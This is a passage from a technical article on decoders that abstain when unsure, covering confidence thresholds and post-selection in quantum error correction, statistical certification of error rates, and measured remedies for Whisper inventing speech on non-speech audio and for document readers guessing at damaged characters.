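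$$m(s) = \max_{\lambda}\, p(\lambda \mid s).$$

The rule accepts a run if m(s) is greater than a threshold c. With A as the set of accepted syndromes, the selective risk is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)\,m(s)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)},$$

which is always below 1 − c, because the fraction is an average of values that all exceed c. The theorem states that no other rule with the same or a lower abort rate has a lower selective risk.

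An exchange argument proves this. Compared with the threshold rule, any rival that aborts no more often rejects some syndromes that the threshold accepts, each with a success probability above c, and accepts others, each with a success probability of c or less. The added syndromes must occur at least as often in total as the removed ones, or the rival would abort more often. Swapping equal amounts can't raise the average success probability. Any surplus also has a success probability of at most c, which is below the average of the threshold's set, so it can't lift the rival's average above the threshold's.

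In the three-qubit example, the threshold keeps the 73% of runs in which both checks pass. Any rule that keeps a different 73% has to replace some of these with runs that the decoder gets right only 90% of the time. Forney's rule for classical codes also accepts a message when its posterior probability is high enough, and the reasoning is similar. In quantum codes, the posterior is for a class of error patterns rather than a single pattern.

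Seip and colleagues give a different proof, which has a reversed inequality in the case where the rival rule aborts less often. The result for a plain threshold still holds, because the exchange argument doesn't use that step. But they also claim that every rule that accepts a subset of what the threshold accepts is optimal, and their own "split" rule is a counterexample. It divides λ into an X part and a Z part and requires the confidence in each to exceed √c. With c = 0.64, each confidence must exceed 0.8. A syndrome with 0.81 for both parts passes with a posterior of 0.66, while a syndrome with 0.70 and 0.98 fails with a posterior of 0.69. If the two are equally common, accepting the second instead of the first lowers the selective risk at the same abort rate.

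Seip and colleagues are right, however, that such a comparison has to hold the fraction of aborted runs fixed. An earlier theorem by English, Williamson and Bartlett instead fixed the number of discarded error patterns. Seip and colleagues construct a case in which a rival rule discards as many patterns as the threshold rule but has an error rate of 1.1% instead of 2.0%. The rival achieves this by discarding patterns that occur more often, so it aborts 19.9% of runs instead of 10%.

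A second theorem in the paper explains why larger codes keep more runs. Every code family has a noise threshold, separate from the confidence threshold, below which larger codes have lower logical error rates. Seip and colleagues prove that below the noise threshold, m(s) approaches 1 for almost all runs as the code grows, so the abort rate falls towards zero for any c below 1. The rise from 67% to 99.6% in Astolfi and Pupillo's results fits this, because their error rate of 1.5% is well below the noise threshold of about 4.1% that they measured for a matching decoder.

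### What a network loses by approximating it

Adding up all error patterns takes too long for large codes, so Seip and colleagues train a transformer to estimate the posterior. Let q(λ | s) be its estimate. The average cross-entropy loss is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\Big[\,H\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\big) + D\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

H is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the syndrome. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate is from the true posterior and is zero only when the two are equal. Perfect training would therefore produce the score the theorem requires.

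Imperfect training can make the network's confidence scores inaccurate. If the scores still rank runs in the true order and the network's answers are still the most probable ones, the risk-coverage curve stays optimal, but a threshold of c no longer guarantees a selective risk below 1 − c. For example, if the network's confidence in an answer is off by up to 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 guarantees a selective risk below 1.5% instead of 1%. If the order is also wrong, the network discards some good runs and accepts worse ones, which worsens the curve.

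A low average loss doesn't rule out confident mistakes on rare inputs. Suppose that a syndrome occurs once in a million runs and that the network gives the true logical effect a probability of 0.001. This mistake adds about 0.000007 to the average loss, too little to notice in a training log. But if the network accepts the run with a confidence of 0.999, the mistake adds one error per million runs, which is the entire error rate that some applications allow.

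The transformer came close to the exact posterior for small codes but was less accurate for larger ones. Seip and colleagues used its outputs to estimate a noise threshold of 17.2% when only the data qubits had errors. The optimal threshold is 18.9%, and matching reaches 14%. Their distance-7 network often failed to converge under phenomenological noise.

At high noise, training sometimes ended in a failure called conditional collapse, in which the network returned the average frequency of each logical effect regardless of the syndrome. Such a network is calibrated, but it can't rank its answers by confidence because it gives the same output every time, like the decoder that transcribes every call as "at nine". Training first at low noise and then raising the noise level in small steps prevented this.

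*Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026) points out that even an ideal network, if trained on a mix of noise levels, learns the posterior for the mixture and not for the noise in a particular test. In the three-qubit example, suppose half the training runs have a flip rate of 1% and half have 10%. After a failed check, the ideal network's confidence is 90.9%. On a machine with a flip rate of 1%, its answers after a failed check are right 99% of the time, but a threshold of 95% would discard them. Supplying the fault probabilities as inputs, as Astolfi and Pupillo do, could let a network avoid this.

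### The logical gap

Matching decoders have a confidence score that needs no training, called the logical gap or complementary gap. A matching decoder explains the syndrome with the set of faults that has the smallest total weight, where a fault of probability p has weight ln((1 − p)/p). A second run forces the decoder to return the best explanation with the opposite logical effect, and the gap is the difference between the two total weights. *Error mitigation for logical circuits using decoder confidence* (2025) gives an example in which the best correction uses three faults and the best opposite one uses five, so the gap is 2 if each fault has weight 1.

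In the three-qubit code, the gap contains the same information as the posterior. At a flip rate of 10%, each additional flip makes an explanation nine times less likely. A failed check leaves a choice between one flip and two, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the confidence is 90%, as in the table. Larger codes usually have many explanations of each kind, and the gap compares only the most likely of each. Suppose one pattern of three faults explains the syndrome, and twenty patterns of four faults explain it with the opposite effect. The gap still gives odds of 9 to 1 for the three-fault pattern. Adding up the probabilities of all the patterns gives odds of 20 to 9 against it, so the decoder's answer is right only 31% of the time.

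Seip and colleagues also criticise an earlier rule by Smith, Brown and Bartlett that divides the gap by the code distance and compares the result with the same cutoff at every noise level. When all faults are equally likely, ignoring the noise level doesn't affect the ranking of runs within a single test. However, the same cutoff corresponds to different levels of reliability at different noise levels. They conclude that the noise level below which a larger code reduces the rule's abort rate differs from the one below which it reduces the logical error rate, so there is a range where a larger code makes fewer errors but aborts more often.

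The gap is nonetheless a strong score. *Efficient Post-Selection for General Quantum LDPC Codes* (Lee, English and Bartlett, 2025) cites earlier work in which discarding runs based on the gap cut error rates about 15-fold and required less than twice as many runs. The paper's own alternative doesn't perform as well as the gap on the surface code.

One result suggests that the logical gap is an imperfect measure of confidence on real machines. *Machine-learned syndrome post-selection for reliable quantum error correction* (2026) trains a model to score runs from the syndrome alone, without using the decoder. In simulations, the model's scores worked about as well as counting failed checks. On experimental data they worked better than counting, and combining them with the gap improved on the gap alone. By the optimality theorem, nothing computed from the syndrome could improve on the exact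 posterior, so the gap must have performed worse than the posterior on that data, possibly because the real noise differed from the noise model used to set the weights.

### Scores for codes with many logical qubits

Computing the gap takes much more work when a code block holds several logical qubits, because the decoder has to find the best explanation for each of up to 4ᵏ combinations of logical effects, where k is the number of logical qubits. Lee and colleagues give the example of a code with 144 data qubits and 12 logical qubits, which has up to 16.8 million combinations. Matching also works only for codes in which a single fault triggers at most two checks. Other fast decoders don't reliably find the best explanation for each combination, so a large gap may only mean that the decoder missed a better alternative.

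Lee and colleagues instead base the confidence score on the clusters of suspected faults that some decoders form and then solve separately. Large clusters indicate faults that are hard to tell apart, so the score combines the sizes of the clusters, or the probabilities of the faults in them, into one number. Computing it requires decoding only once. In simulations of the 144-qubit code, discarding 1% of runs at a physical error rate of 0.1% cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 1,000. At a physical error rate of 0.3%, a similar improvement required discarding 19% of runs.

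*Soft decoding for quantum LDPC codes with experimental validation* (Aydin, Tham and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler by-product, the number of steps the decoder takes. The decoder repeatedly updates its estimate of each fault's probability until the most likely faults explain the syndrome. If it gets stuck, it takes the fault it is least certain about and continues along two branches, one assuming the fault occurred and the other assuming it did not. The score is the total number of updates before the first valid explanation, and the software discards any run that exceeds a cutoff. For the same 144-qubit code at a physical error rate of 0.1%, discarding 0.1% of runs cut the logical error rate 78-fold. The cutoff also saves time because it ends the longest searches early.

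This score works less well for some codes. For one with 22 logical qubits, discarding 0.01% of runs reduced errors only 3.1-fold. Aydin and colleagues therefore added an agreement test for runs with an intermediate number of updates. The decoder runs a second time with lower probabilities for the faults it chose the first time, and the software accepts the run only if the logical result stays the same. This raised the factor to 23. The best result, a 580-fold reduction with 0.1% of runs discarded, came from the combined rule on a code with two logical qubits. (They chose the cutoffs to maximise the reduction, so these factors may be somewhat flattering unless separate runs produced the final figures.)

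Their simulated protocol measures the same logical value four times and restarts unless all four results match. For the code with two logical qubits, this rule alone restarted 7.9% of runs. Adding the cutoff on the number of updates raised the restart rate to 8.4% and cut the rate of wrong results by a further factor of 210. Most of the errors that passed the agreement test were therefore cases in which all four results were wrong together, and the cutoff removed nearly all of them.

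To test the cutoff experimentally, Aydin and colleagues at the quantum-computing company IonQ reanalysed data from one of its trapped-ion machines. The original analysis had found that logical qubits in five codes lasted about as long as physical ones. The cutoff more than doubled the fitted logical lifetimes of all five, at average rejection rates of 2.6 to 5.6% per round of checks. Over ten rounds, those rates would leave between 77% and 56% of runs. The experiment discarded many more runs than the simulations, where rejecting one in a thousand was enough for far larger gains, but it shows that the score picks out unreliable runs under real noise.

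### Certifying a threshold

A steep risk-coverage curve doesn't establish that the accepted answers meet a strict limit. For that, an engineer fixes the threshold, collects n fresh accepted answers and counts the errors. If the true selective risk is r and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

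$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A claim of at most one error in a million therefore needs about three million accepted answers without an error. (The 3,688 images in the watermark benchmark, for a limit of one in a thousand, come from a two-sided interval, which replaces 3 with about 3.7.) A few errors don't rule out the claim, but they make it more expensive to support:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Accepted answers needed for one in a million |
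|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

Only accepted answers count towards n. At the distance-3 surface code's coverage of 67%, collecting three million accepted answers takes about 4.5 million runs.

To pass reliably, a decoder also needs a true error rate well below the claimed one. If its true error rate is exactly one in a million, it gets through three million answers without an error only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate has to be about one in 28 million.

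The engineer must not choose the threshold on the data used to certify it. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and reports the best has had 20 chances to get lucky. One simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% by 20, which raises the bound for zero errors from 3/n to about 6/n.

Three million runs are feasible for simulated quantum codes. Astolfi and Pupillo's network takes about 5 milliseconds per run on their largest code with several logical qubits, so it would need a little over four hours. For speech, if a person needs one minute to check a transcript, three million transcripts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. For most decoders of speech and images, a realistic claim is closer to one error in a thousand answers, which requires checking 3,000 answers.

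Passing the test shows only that the average error rate over accepted answers is low enough for the kind of damage in the test data. Suppose 1% of accepted answers come from a noisier type of recording, and one in 20,000 of those answers is wrong. They add only one error in two million to the overall rate, so the decoder can meet an overall limit of one in a million while exceeding it 50-fold for those recordings. To certify the same limit for that group, the engineer would need three million accepted answers from it alone.

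## Getting speech and document readers to return nothing

Speech recognisers and document readers return free text. Any sequence of words could be a real message, so no parity check can expose an invented one. But the format also allows them to return nothing. A recogniser that writes a transcript piece by piece can stop before the first word, and a document reader can leave a gap. Whether they do depends on their training and on the software around them.

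### What counts as returning nothing

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. The usual accuracy measure, word error rate, is undefined for these recordings because it divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Speech researchers instead measure the share of these recordings for which the recogniser returns text. This is a false acceptance rate, but they call it a hallucination rate.

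*AURA* (2026) reports two versions of this rate. One counts any output, even a single full stop. The other counts only output that still contains text after a standard clean-up.

Models that reply in sentences are harder to score. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about sound, includes a question about what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. One model answered "Kids are talking by the door." The benchmark counts "There is white noise" as correct but lists "I don't know" among the errors. A human reader would take both as abstentions, but software that files transcripts automatically could record either as the speaker's words, a problem that returning an empty string avoids.

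Damage to a document often covers only part of a field. If a stain hides two digits of an invoice number, the right output gives the other digits and marks the two gaps. Omitting the hidden digits without marking the gaps produces a shorter number that looks complete.

A decoder that never returns anything would score perfectly on the speech test, so each result on empty inputs needs to be paired with a result on real speech or legible text.

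### How often Whisper invents speech

Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into vectors, and its decoder uses them to write the transcript one token at a time.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 301,317 audio files. They took these from four sound collections, removed everything whose labels suggested voices or music, and added artificial noise and silence. Whisper returned text for 121,378 files (40.3%), not counting transcripts that contained only punctuation.

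A quarter of the inventions were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching." Others credited subtitles to the volunteer community Amara, which suggests that they came from the video captions in Whisper's training data. When the sound contains no evidence of words, the decoder defaults to common phrases, as the "at nine" transcriber did.

A test from September 2026 gives much higher rates. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, used 1,810 clips without speech. The results for large-v3 were:

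| Clips | Number | Words returned | Any output returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

Overall, the model returned words for about 92% of the clips. (Some of the music may contain singing, because the source doesn't say which tracks have vocals.)

Rates are far lower for recordings of people talking, but the inventions are harder to spot. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection for studying the language disorder aphasia. As Zolkepli recounts, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia. *CrisperWhisper*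 (2024) later presented a Whisper variant that produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

An experiment by Barański and colleagues supports the link with pauses. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before the speech, after it, or both. The share of transcripts containing a loop or a phrase from a list of typical inventions rose from 0.3% with one-second additions to 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Pure silence had nearly the same effect as other sounds. This method misses inventions that aren't on the list, so the true rates are probably higher.

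### Why the baseline rates differ

Three papers report different hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 on the same 8,732 street sounds from the UrbanSound8K collection. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, count every non-empty transcript and get 99.97%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, first discard the clips to which Whisper assigns a high probability of containing no speech, which leaves 76.08%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, count every clip that would pass Whisper's built-in filter, whatever the transcript contains, and get 95.98%.

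Published rates vary partly because some authors count any output, even punctuation alone, while others count only words. Zolkepli says this choice makes rates for the same model and audio differ more than tenfold. But in Zolkepli's own results, it changes the rate for large-v3 by a factor of 1.6 at most, so filters and recordings must account for most of a tenfold gap.

Clip length also affects how often Whisper returns text. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings to fixed lengths, and Whisper returned text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. But it returned text for about 41% of a separate set of uncut ten-second clips, so length alone doesn't determine the rate.

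How researchers find their clips can matter even more. Zolkepli searched several speech collections for failures and found them in about 55% of clips from AudioSet, which is unedited YouTube audio, and 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, but its editors kept only the parts with speech. A test on material like GigaSpeech would make the problem look negligible.

One baseline may be a copying error. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the same rate on the FSD50K sound collection, 21.35%, for two very different models, small and large-v3. Aparin and colleagues measured 80.8% and 73.6% on a similar selection from that collection.

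A builder therefore can't conclude that a remedy with a 15% rate in one paper is better than one with a 27% rate in another. Comparisons within a single study are safer.

### A speech detector in front

The simplest remedy is a voice activity detector, a small separate model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. The software sends only those parts to Whisper and returns nothing for the rest, so Whisper can't output made-up text there.

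Barański and colleagues tested two detectors on speech surrounded by other sounds, along with a filter that removes loops and typical invented phrases from the finished transcript:

| Setup | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 104.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 68.3% |
| Loop and phrase filter | 17.1% |
| Silero detector | 8.0% |
| Silero detector and filter | 6.5% |

The word error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. The paper also reports that the filter left no hallucinations, but the researchers detected hallucinations by looking for loops and listed phrases, which the filter removes, so the word error rate is the fairer comparison.

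A good speech detector seems to do almost no harm to the transcription of clear speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, which adds speech detection to Whisper, on audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Its detector rejected none of the speech clips, and the word error rate fell from 4.06% to 2.67% on the easier recordings, perhaps because WhisperX also divides the audio differently. Audiobook narrators speak clearly, however, so this result is weak evidence about how well detectors handle whispered, slurred or distant speech.

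Detectors also fail on some sounds. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classifies only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. If Whisper returned text for every clip that Silero let through, the false acceptance rate would still be 39%. Anyone relying on a detector should test it on the noises its microphones will pick up.

### Whisper's own thresholds

Whisper has a built-in filter that discards a segment only if two conditions hold. By default, the decoder must assign a probability above 0.6 to a special no-speech marker, and the average log-probability of the tokens in the transcript must be below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability below 37%.

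Removing a transcript only when it has both a low log-probability and a high no-speech probability protects real speech but lets fluent invented transcripts through. Aparin and colleagues found that invented transcripts often had high log-probabilities and low no-speech probabilities, so they met neither condition for removal.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used the no-speech probability alone and varied the threshold. For Whisper's medium model, they measured:

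| No-speech threshold | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.75% | 5.46% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 | 29.49% | 5.48% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 20.42% | 5.54% | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 13.08% | 5.77% | 0.80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 more than halves the false acceptance rate and loses fewer than 1% of speech clips. This one-line code change is worthwhile, but lowering the threshold hardly helps large-v3, where a threshold of 0.5 reduced the average rate only from 47.2% to 46.0%. The larger model's no-speech probability evidently stays low on much of the audio without speech.

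Zolkepli points out that the filter is part of Whisper's original transcription software, not the model. vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, offers neither threshold. A company that moves Whisper to vLLM may therefore see more invented text even though the model hasn't changed.

A phrase filter works on any server, but it has to leave out phrases people really say. Barański and colleagues kept "thank you" off their list for this reason, even though it was the most common invented phrase. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list from one part of ESC-50. It reduced the rate of invented text from 44.25% to 38.75% on the rest of that collection, but only from 76.08% to 75.41% on UrbanSound8K.

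Beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts instead of extending only the best one, makes invented text more common. When Barański and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to five, the share of padded recordings with invented text rose from 19.5% to 28.2%, and typical phrases made up a larger part of that text.

### Fine-tuning on noise with empty transcripts

A builder who can retrain Whisper can train it on non-speech audio with an empty transcript as the target. Wang and colleagues did this with 105 hours of noise and music. Training the whole decoder reduced the false acceptance rate on UrbanSound8K to 0.01%, but raised the word error rate on speech to 100%, the same as a recogniser that always returns nothing. The training set contained no speech, so an empty transcript was always the right answer. This is the reverse of the problem with the 65-option decoder.

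To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the decoder most responsible. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads, components that select which earlier information to use. They switched off one head position at a time and counted the invented transcripts. Switching off three positions together cut the rate of invented transcripts from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clean speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. They then switched the heads back on and trained only those three on the noise. This lowered the rate of invented transcripts to 15.51%, with a word error rate of 2.19% on clean speech.

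This is a small drawback for such a large reduction. However, the heads were chosen on UrbanSound8K and the result was reported on the same collection, so the rate on new kinds of noise could be higher. The drawback was also measured only on audiobooks.

Zolkepli's tests show that such a check can miss a model's tendency to return nothing even when someone is speaking. A Malay version of Whisper whose training data included non-speech audio returned words for only 9.3% of the sounds in the "other" category. But it also recovered only 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68.0% for the model its developers had started from. It returned nothing for 58% of clips in which the same word or phrase recurs several times.

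Such a model needs training examples in which the phrases it tends to invent are spoken in the audio. Zolkepli collected these phrases, had speech synthesis software read them aloud, and added 22,845 of the recordings to the training data. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 twice under each of 33 settings, once with the spoken phrases and once without. The model trained with them returned words for fewer voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and recovered more phrases that were actually spoken in 32.

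The model that Zolkepli calls the best compares with its counterpart like this:

| Model | Voice-free recordings with words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

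The voice-free recordings come from a pool of clips on which a model had already failed, so 99.9% isn't a typical rate for the original. The gain in recovered phrases may also be somewhat overstated, because the test and training phrases come from the same synthesis process. The model also narrowly exceeds the maximum English word error rate of 4.0% that Zolkepli sets elsewhere in the paper.

Even so, the pairs are good evidence that training on empty targets must also include examples of speech. English tests are not enough, because every fine-tuned model did worse than the original across the 58 languages, including the models whose English accuracy stayed the same.

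This problem does not show up in the training loss. Models trained without the spoken phrases were worse, but their median final loss was about half that of models trained with them, because 77% of their targets were empty and easy to predict.

### Changing activations while the model runs

A builder who can't retrain Whisper can still alter its activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Aparin and colleagues do this in the encoder:

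1. They run Whisper on noise and record the activations.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, translates each activation vector into thousands of features, of which only 50 are active at once.
3. A simple classifier finds the features that best predict whether a clip will pass Whisper's no-speech filter.
4. At run time, the software shifts between 10 and 25 of these features away from the values typical of clips that pass, and converts the result back into activations.

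On 26,963 test clips, this lowered the share that passed the filter from 72.6% to 14.1% for the small model and from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3. (Some of the clips contain human voices, so text isn't always wrong.) The abstract describes the cost on speech as small, but the full results are less favourable:

| Model | English word error rate, audiobooks | Chinese character error rate, read speech |
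|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Small, changed | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 2.11% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3, changed in two layers | 3.70% | 59.92% |
| Large-v3, changed in the last layer only | 2.38% | 42.87% |

The changed models are of little use for Chinese. Aparin and colleagues think this is partly because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. For English, changing only the last layer of large-v3 looks like the better choice. It leaves the share of accepted clips at 29.0% instead of 27.3% and avoids most of the additional word errors.

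Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change the decoder instead. They compare its activations on two groups of noise clips, those for which Whisper invents text and those for which it returns nothing, and find the few directions in which the groups differ most. If the rows of a matrix B are these directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the software replaces an activation vector h with

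$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})\,B.$$

With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along those directions. Whisper's no-speech probability then rises on noise, so the ordinary threshold catches more of it. In the "gated" version, the software first runs Whisper normally and repeats the decoding with the change only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The paper compares both versions of this method with simpler remedies on large-v3:

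| Setup | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate, easier / harder speech | Speech clips rejected, easier / harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, threshold 0.6 | 47.2% | 4.06% / 5.87% | 0.04% / 0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 46.0% | 4.15% / 5.87% | 0.08% / 0% |
| WhisperX detector | 5.2% | 2.67% / 4.74% | 0% / 0% |
| Change applied to every clip | 0.85% | 12.95% / 13.13% | 10.50% / 11.47% |
| Gated change | 4.1% | 6.17% / 6.57% | 2.86% / 1.40% |

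The rates in the second column are averages over three sound collections and include the doubtful 21.35% figure. The gated method lets through about one percentage point less noise than the detector, but it rejects 1–3% of speech clips and makes more errors in the rest. On this evidence, a detector is the better first choice, and changing activations makes sense mainly where a separate detector isn't practical. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest sending rejected clips to a person or a second recogniser, which would reduce the harm from rejecting real speech.

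### Training a model to notice a poor signal

The remedies so far adapt recognisers that tend to output text rather than nothing. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build an estimate of signal quality into the recogniser. The title refers to whispered speech, and the model is based on Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, not OpenAI's Whisper. Whispering is a hard test for abstention because it sounds much like noise, so a recogniser sensitive enough to detect it may also output words when the only sound is a fan.

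A small added network learns to predict the pitch of the voice from the encoder's output and to fill in parts of that output hidden during training. It assigns low confidence to moments where its pitch prediction is poor, and the decoder attends less to them. The network also summarises the quality of the whole recording in a vector, which the decoder receives before it starts generating text.

The model returned text for 4.5% of 1,000 noise clips, some of which contained speech too faint to transcribe. Four comparison models returned text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the clips. The model's accuracy on real speech remained close to the best. It got 1.91% of words wrong on clean audiobooks, compared with 1.51% for the best comparison model, and 1.31% of characters wrong on whispered Chinese, compared with 1.58%. A model that was simply less likely to output text for any audio would have missed more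 of the whispers.

It's less clear that the estimate of signal quality caused the improvement on noise. Xu and colleagues also trained the model on 200 hours of pure noise during fine-tuning, which alone could have had the same effect. They credit the summary vector, but their tests of the separate components measured only errors on whispered speech. Repeating the noise test without the added network would settle the question.

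### Marked gaps in damaged documents

Document readers built on multimodal language models, which process both images and text, similarly tend to fill in what isn't visible. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark for this tendency with 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts and other documents. A typical question asks for an identity number that is partly covered.

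To make the questions, they located every character of the answer in the image and applied random damage such as blur or a covering patch. They then showed crops of the damaged characters to several multimodal models, including a GPT model, which judged whether each character was still visible. People checked the results. The annotations distinguish three cases:

- A clear character belongs in the answer.
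- A damaged character that a person could still recognise also belongs in the answer, but the model should list it as unclear.
- An unrecognisable character should appear as a space.

He and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, on worked examples of this task and then with reinforcement learning. For each image, the model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward combines scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. Each score is

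$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}},$$

where the edit distance is the number of characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer.

For example, suppose damage hides the letters "ti" in "Beautiful". The score for the final answer would then be:

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| "Beau", two spaces, "ful" | 1.00 |
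| "Beautiful" | 0.78 |
| "Beauful" | 0.78 |
| nothing | 0 |

The reward is higher when the model marks a gap than when it guesses, even if the guess is right. Omitting letters without marking the gap scores no better than guessing, and returning nothing scores worst. The model therefore learns to abstain on single characters, but not on a whole field that is partly legible.

The trained model scored 58.05 on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the other models at 35.03, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 30.21 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.56. These models were current in 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems released since. The training didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on undamaged text.

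He and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement in accuracy without hallucinations, but much of it may come from learning the required answer format. GPT-4o read ordinary documents almost as well as the trained model, yet it scored 22.78 on the clear characters and 36.13 on the unclear ones. It could probably read the clear characters but didn't list them in the expected way. The worked examples alone brought the trained model to 52.20, so reinforcement learning with the special reward added only about six points.

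That reward did help with damaged characters. When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the score on unclear ones was 44.15, compared with 61.34 for the full reward. But none of these scores directly measures how often a model invents text. A simpler test, which the annotations would allow, is to count how many unrecognisable characters a model replaces with a letter or digit instead of a space.

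## Testing whether abstention holds under heavier corruption

A certified threshold covers only the kind of damage in the test data. To find out what a decoder does beyond that, an engineer has to damage the inputs further while keeping the threshold fixed.

### The corruption sweep

1. Freeze the decoder, the threshold and any preprocessing.
2. Take messages with known content, including rare ones, and damage each at about ten levels, from no damage to complete destruction. Add some inputs that never carried a message.
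3. At every level, count right answers, abstentions and undetected errors as shares of all inputs, so that the three add up to 100%. For the inputs without a message, count false acceptances.
4. Repeat the sweep with kinds of corruption that played no part in training or in choosing the threshold. If the engineer tuned a speech recogniser on hiss, the new kinds might be echo, dropped packets and a second voice.
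5. Plot the three shares against the level of damage, with one plot for each kind of corruption.

In a good result, abstentions replace correct answers as corruption increases. The error rate among the few remaining answers may still be very high, as it was for the bounded-distance decoder on pure noise, so the key measure is the share of all inputs that produce an undetected error.

In a bad result, undetected errors rise while coverage stays high. This can happen even to a decoder that calculates probabilities exactly. Suppose a sender repeats one bit 31 times, and the decoder takes a majority vote. The decoder assumes a flip rate of 10%, so each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds by nine. A lead of one vote gives 90% confidence, and a lead of three gives 99.86%. With a confidence threshold of 99%, the decoder abstains only when the vote is 16 to 15.

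| True flip rate | Right message | Undetected error | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.96% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 97.6% | 0.34% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 6.8% | 15.2% |
| 50% (pure noise) | 36.0% | 36.0% | 28.0% |

On pure noise, the decoder answers 72% of the time with a stated confidence of at least 99.86%, and half of those answers are wrong. A test that stopped at a flip rate of 20% would have found almost no sign of this problem. A stricter rule, under which the decoder answers only if at most seven bits disagree with the majority, loses about 1% of messages at a flip rate of 10% and accepts 0.33% of pure noise.

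The middle corruption levels matter as well as the two extremes. The transcriber that defaulted to "at nine" was less confident when the damage was moderate than when no evidence remained, so its abstentions could peak in the middle of the sweep and then fall as corruption increases.

### Distance from the ideal curve

A sweep with a fixed threshold shows that abstention has failed but not why. The score may have stopped separating right answers from wrong ones, or it may still separate them at a different cutoff. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the separation by comparing a classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a is the accuracy without abstention and c is the coverage, the ideal accuracy among accepted answers is

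$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a.\end{cases}$$

The selective classification gap is this ideal minus the classifier's accuracy at the same coverage. The earlier decoder with 100 errors in 1,000 answers had a selective risk of 5.8% at 90% coverage, where the ideal risk is zero, so its gap there is 5.8 percentage points. At 75% coverage the gap is 2 points.

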